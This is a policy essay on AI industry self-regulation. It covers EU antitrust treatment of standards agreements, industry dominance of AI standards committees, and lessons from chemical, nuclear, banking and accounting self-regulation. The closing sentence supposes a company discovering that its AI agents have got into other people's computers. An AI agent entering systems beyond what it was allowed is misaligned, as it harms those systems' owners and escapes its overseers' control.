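The EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but a company can defend one by showing that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on standards is normally lawful if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and the standard is available on fair terms. The Forum's guidance is voluntary, but only its members help to write it. A compulsory standard would be a better minimum for safety, but it would not meet these conditions and would need a fuller defence.

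In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to raise the minimum energy efficiency of washing machines by agreeing to stop making the least efficient ones, partly because society as a whole would benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An agreement among Forum members not to test AI more thoroughly than their shared guidance requires would resemble the carmakers' agreement, because it would also turn a minimum into a maximum.

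Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, wrote that companies wanting an antitrust waiver in Europe have nobody to ask. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new legal questions, but this doesn't protect a company as fully as a waiver would. The EU's antitrust chief said in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition can help, for example by letting customers leave an unsafe developer, but it does less for people harmed by a model they never chose to use.

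### Who takes part in writing the rules

Company staff are also well represented in formal standards committees. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that industry supplies most of the members of JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Academics and civil society groups can join, but many lack the money or don't know they can. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that about 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

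The number of members doesn't measure influence, since national standards bodies vote on the final texts, but the members' expertise also matters. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the vast majority of participants represented the AI industry and had technical backgrounds, although European standards are also supposed to protect fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool rejects women, but how large a gap between women's and men's rejection rates is acceptable is a political and legal question.

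JTC 21 can also adopt texts from ISO and IEC. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that this could further reduce the influence of citizens and small European firms, because experts from around the world write those texts. Standards bodies also charge for copies, which adds to small companies' costs. In 2024 the EU's highest court recognised an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and ISO and IEC have gone to court to protect their sales.

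At least in public comments on American AI proposals, however, businesses did not overwhelm regulators with evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked samples by hand. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many.

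The study counted citations without measuring influence or judging the quality of the sources, and companies can also lobby officials privately. Civil society groups also cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

### The case for company-written standards

Governments could not have written good guidance on testing frontier models without the developers, because few outsiders see the test results. But businesses cite few sources in their comments to regulators, which suggests that companies don't necessarily share what they know when asked. The companies' expertise is a stronger reason to consult them and require disclosure than to let them decide how much risk the public should accept.

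Lawmakers also benefit from copying a method that someone has already tried. Californian legislators could describe a frontier AI framework, and see which parts were workable, because a dozen companies had written one. But companies can share the same gaps, such as the lack of a good process for discovering new kinds of danger.

The companies' most persuasive argument is that without their standards there may be no rule at all. Newsom vetoed the stricter Californian bill, and the White House dropped its plan for a supervised standards body. In such cases a company-written standard is better than nothing, provided that it doesn't displace something stricter. That may have happened in New York, where the governor had a weaker Californian law to copy when the RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases, though she might have rejected the ban anyway.

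### Rules to limit capture

The most common proposals would open the drafting process to other people and reduce the industry's control over it.

Under an open comment process, a standards body would publish drafts, accept comments from anyone and explain why it rejected the main objections. Tran and colleagues' results support this approach, because universities and civil society groups supplied evidence that businesses had not provided. The explanations matter because an analysis they cite found that about two-thirds of federal agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Some of those comments may have deserved rejection, but nobody can tell which ones unless the agencies give their reasons.

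Open membership doesn't by itself stop companies from controlling a standard. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390, and many governments had adopted the association's code as law. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability against Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit. Limiting the votes of any one interest group would have prevented this. Members who represent the public also need time and expertise. The EU already pays groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part in standards work, though they don't vote on the final standards.

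**Independent funding.** Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, more technical expertise in government, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. Their proposals would apply much more widely than that of Nguyen and colleagues, who suggested keeping industry money out of drafting at the Standards Authority. Companies could still contribute through a compulsory levy that a public body distributes, because none could then withdraw its money after a decision it disliked.

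If a standard expires, for example after two years, its drafters have to justify it again, and companies can't rely on an outdated test indefinitely. But companies that dislike a rule may be able to end it just by delaying its renewal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the Senate bill on AI cooperation partly copies, lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time. Companies went without its legal protection until Congress temporarily restored it in November. The Senate bill has no expiry date. A better rule would put an expiry date on the list of approved tests but keep the duty to test in force, with the old list applying until a new one was ready.

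## Industry-written standards in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, banks and accountants helped to write rules for their own fields long before AI developers did. Governments ignored some of these rules, relied on others and made some compulsory. Researchers have measured many of the results, so these fields offer better evidence of how industry-written rules work than AI's short history does.

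### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged them all. Canadian companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989.

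The association, whose board consisted of chemical executives, wrote ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what functions companies should perform but set no limits on pollution. A member had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could in theory comply by using less office paper. Every member had to take part, assess its own progress each year and submit a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel members but had expelled none by 2000, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A UN summit recognised the programme in 2002, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). No American law required companies to follow it.

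In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file by law. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

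Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came mainly from non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some firms had probably joined for the reputation without making the effort, but acknowledged that members might only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

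The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, adding the outside checks that had been missing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The two studies share two researchers, so they are not fully independent. A likely explanation is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, while the company still chose its own targets. Proposals to certify an AI developer's processes could have the same weakness.

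Responsible Care spread to 53 countries, but its obligations differed between them. *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many countries a company could belong to the national chemical association without adopting the programme.

### Nuclear power: inspections by other operators

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member utilities. INPO writes standards that often exceed federal requirements.

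INPO's inspections are demanding. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, described teams of about 20 people, a third of them borrowed from other utilities for the inspection. INPO inspected every site every two years, and each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. It graded sites from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president shared all the grades with the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

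Several pressures make utilities comply. The industry's mutual insurer charges less for plants with top grades, and the commission expected the insurer to consider withdrawing cover from any utility that left INPO. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The NRC eventually shut the plant, INPO's industry panel condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

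The government has not turned INPO's standards into general law, but it relies on them. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) contains a chapter by INPO explaining that the regulator uses INPO's operating data and recognises the value of its training accreditation. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the utility hasn't reported, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it.

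American plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns, and the country has had no comparable accident. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every licensed operator has always been a member, which leaves no comparison group, and the NRC was also demanding more. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (NEI, 2020), published by the industry's trade association, credits the regulator and the utilities as well as INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial. INPO keeps its grades confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. The NRC publishes its own assessments, and *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies,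 2026) reports that five reactors needed extra inspection after 2025.

INPO's success may now be weakening the system that supports it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, and some of the others were undecided.

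### Banking: credit ratings and banks' own models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a public body of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Its Basel II rules, published in June 2004, nonetheless used private measurements of risk. Banks could use grades from credit-rating agencies, and those with approved models could use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Banks had pressed for this approach, and in 1996 the committee had already accepted their models for trading losses.

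The basic requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, after weighting them for risk:

capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

A $100 million security with a top rating had a risk weight of 20%, so the bank needed $1.6 million of capital. At a weight of 100%, it needed $8 million. Under the models, a bank making a typical $100 million company loan needed about $7.4 million if it estimated the yearly chance of default at 1%, and about $5.6 million if it estimated 0.5%. A bank could cut its required capital by $1.8 million by halving its estimate, without making the loan any safer.

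National laws made the rules binding, and supervisors had to approve the models. The EU wrote Basel II into law in 2006 and began applying it in 2007, but American banks were still under older rules when the 2008 crisis came. The crisis was therefore an imperfect test of Basel II, though it did test both tools the committee had borrowed.

Credit ratings of mortgage securities failed badly. American rules from 2001 required banks to hold $4 million of capital against $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million against the same amount of top-rated securities made from such loans. Banks therefore had a reason to want top ratings, and the companies that issued the securities paid the rating agencies. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

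Banks' assessments of their own risks were little better. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to judge the danger of a fall in house prices.

The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later studied German loan records and found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, especially when they had more to gain. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers and found that differences in their estimates could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by up to two percentage points in either direction.

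Governments then reduced their reliance on both credit ratings and banks' internal models. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited the benefit banks could get from their own models, so that a bank's total risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. Regulators could treat capability thresholds similarly by letting each developer run its own tests but requiring safeguards whenever an AI model passed a common benchmark, whatever the developer's tests showed.

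### Accounting: a private board and a public veto

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, has since 2001 written the rules that companies in most countries use to report profits, debts and losses. Its members are mostly accountants, former company executives, investors and former regulators, and its funders have included large accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions require its standards for all or most listed companies. The main exception is the United States, which requires American companies to use American standards.

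Companies follow international accounting standards because the law requires it, auditors check their accounts, and securities regulators can act against them. The EU has required listed companies to use the standards since 2005, but it must endorse each new standard before it applies. A technical group advises the European Commission on whether the standard gives a fair picture of a company's finances and serves the European public good. The member states then vote on it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can object.

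The EU used this power in 2004, when it adopted a standard on financial instruments without some parts that banks disliked. In October 2008 European leaders wanted to let banks stop valuing some assets at collapsed market prices. The board changed its rules within days and without its usual public consultation, partly because it feared that the EU would otherwise make the change itself. The power to refuse a standard gives elected governments a say over a private board, but also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the standard.

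Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found in 2013 that, after the standards were adopted, shares became easier to trade mainly in five EU countries that had strengthened their enforcement of reporting rules at about the same time. Elsewhere, the standards alone had little effect.

Outside Europe, AI law has nothing quite like the step in which a regulator endorses an industry standard. The European Commission can decline to list a harmonised standard, but California's SB 53 gives no official the job of accepting or rejecting an industry practice.

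### Who gains influence when private bodies write global rules

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli ask why governments hand rule-making to private bodies and who benefits. They distinguish between rules that emerge from competition among private groups and rules written by a single body that everyone recognises, such as the IASB or ISO. Companies with large market shares can impose their own standards when standards compete, but when one body writes the standard, companies gain influence by learning about proposals early and agreeing on a common position.

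Büthe and Mattli argue that this second kind of influence depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body. Their surveys of companies support this. European companies did well at ISO and IEC because each European country has one main standards body that gathers a national position, while the United States has many competing ones. In accounting, American and British companies had the advantage because their national systems already resembled the IASB.

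The Frontier Model Forum is in the competitive category because other developers are free to follow different guidance. Its American members can spread their practices simply because their models are widely used. Büthe and Mattli's argument suggests that if the same practices went to ISO, European standards bodies would gain influence and the American companies would have to work through INCITS from an early stage.

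The political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes between private bodies whose authority comes from governments and those that write rules first and then persuade others to follow them. The Forum is the second kind, and the planned Standards Authority would be too, unless legislators later gave it powers like FINRA's.

### What separates the better records from the worse

| Case | Outside inspection | Sanction | Government in reserve | Do firms suffer from one another's accidents? |
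|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None required at first; certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | General pollution law, not tied to the codes | Yes, through reputation |
| INPO | Teams of staff and peers every two years | Grades, insurance costs, suspension | The NRC can close a plant | Yes, through reputation and shared liability |
| Basel II | Supervisors approved banks' models | Legal penalties | Yes, but it relied on banks' own estimates | Yes, through panics |
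| Accounting standards | Auditors and national enforcers | Securities law | Yes, with a veto in the EU | Only slightly |
| Frontier AI | By invitation, outside the EU | None from the Forum | Partial | Partly |

INPO's record looks best, and it is the only case that clearly meets all four conditions. But banking had supervisors, penalties and firms whose failure could bring down others, and it still failed because supervisors depended on the banks' own measurements of risk. Inspectors therefore have to examine the hazard itself. INPO's teams watch operators handle simulated emergencies, whereas companies could meet Responsible Care's codes with a well-documented management system.

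The closest equivalent to outside inspection in AI is METR's access to Anthropic's internal tools, which other developers don't have to match. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) uses inspectors from rival companies, which would be hard to copy because AI companies compete on secret methods. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the same problem with oil companies, which it said would also want assurances about antitrust law. Independent assessors would be easier to admit, but they cost money. INPO spends about $110 million a year on 22 members, or $5 million each, while the Forum's 2025 revenue was $500,000 per member.

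**Sanctions.** King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", because a trade association has neither the legal freedom nor much wish to punish its own members. The Forum has published no penalties. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation, and proposes that Congress supply the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight it lacks. The commission would probably have had doubts about using an existing trade body, since it considered the American Petroleum Institute unfit to police oil companies because of its lobbying. The Forum's policy against lobbying partly answers this concern.

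European and Californian authorities can penalise developers, but no American agency has a general power to stop an unsafe model as the NRC can stop a reactor, and no regulator routinely receives the Forum's findings. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more optimistic, concluding from a study of aviation and nuclear power that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI. This is compatible with the table if such initiatives add to public oversight, as they did in the nuclear industry.

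Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to let others do the work. Nuclear operators have a stronger incentive to cooperate because the law makes them pay for one another's accidents. Reddy explains in a commentary on AI liability that, under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator owes extra premiums of up to roughly $160 million per reactor if a major accident happens at any plant.

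AI developers have no such arrangement. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued only OpenAI, and a competitor could have gained customers. A similar law for AI might make each frontier developer liable for up to $1 billion after any covered developer's catastrophe. Each would then have a financial reason to demand inspections of the others. The combined payments would still be too small for the worst cases, and Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million.

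### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear hazards change slowly. American utilities run a small number of known designs at fixed sites, so a lesson from one plant can remain useful for decades. A two-year inspection cycle suits these plants, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time. An AI equivalent of INPO would need to monitor developers continuously and examine new models during training. Reactor safety standards also improve as operators gain experience with the same machines, while a new AI model may have abilities that nobody has had to control before.

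Success is also easier to measure in the older industries. Factories report their emissions in pounds, reactor operators record each emergency shutdown, and borrowers default often enough for supervisors to compare a bank's forecasts with its actual losses. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a law required companies to publish comparable data every year. AI developers publish results from different tests run with different methods, and the catastrophe that matters most may have no precedent. Banking is the closest parallel, because models built on data from calm years gave little warning of a crash.

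AI developers also face more competition than nuclear utilities did when INPO began. Government regulation limited competition among utilities then, so a plant that spent more on safety rarely lost customers to one that spent less. Utilities could recover much of their spending through regulated prices. AI developers compete directly for customers and investors, so one developer's delay can benefit its rivals. Voluntary compliance is therefore under more commercial pressure in AI than it was in nuclear power, which makes a sanction more important.

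INPO was designed to prevent accidents by licensed operators whom the government could identify. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, unlike a reactor, and the people who misuse it may have no connection with its developer. INPO's methods would therefore fit a failure such as the Hugging Face break-in better than a terrorist's use of a downloaded model.

Frontier developers also have fewer arrangements for responding when prevention fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that their policies concentrate on tests and release decisions and neglect a coordinated response. Companies underinvest in this because each would bear its own costs while everyone shared the benefits. Mengesha proposes adapting arrangements from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including agreed protocols and permanent forums for companies and authorities. These could start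 before anyone settles which capability thresholds are right, since a company that discovers its agents have got into someone else's computers needs to know immediately whom to contact.
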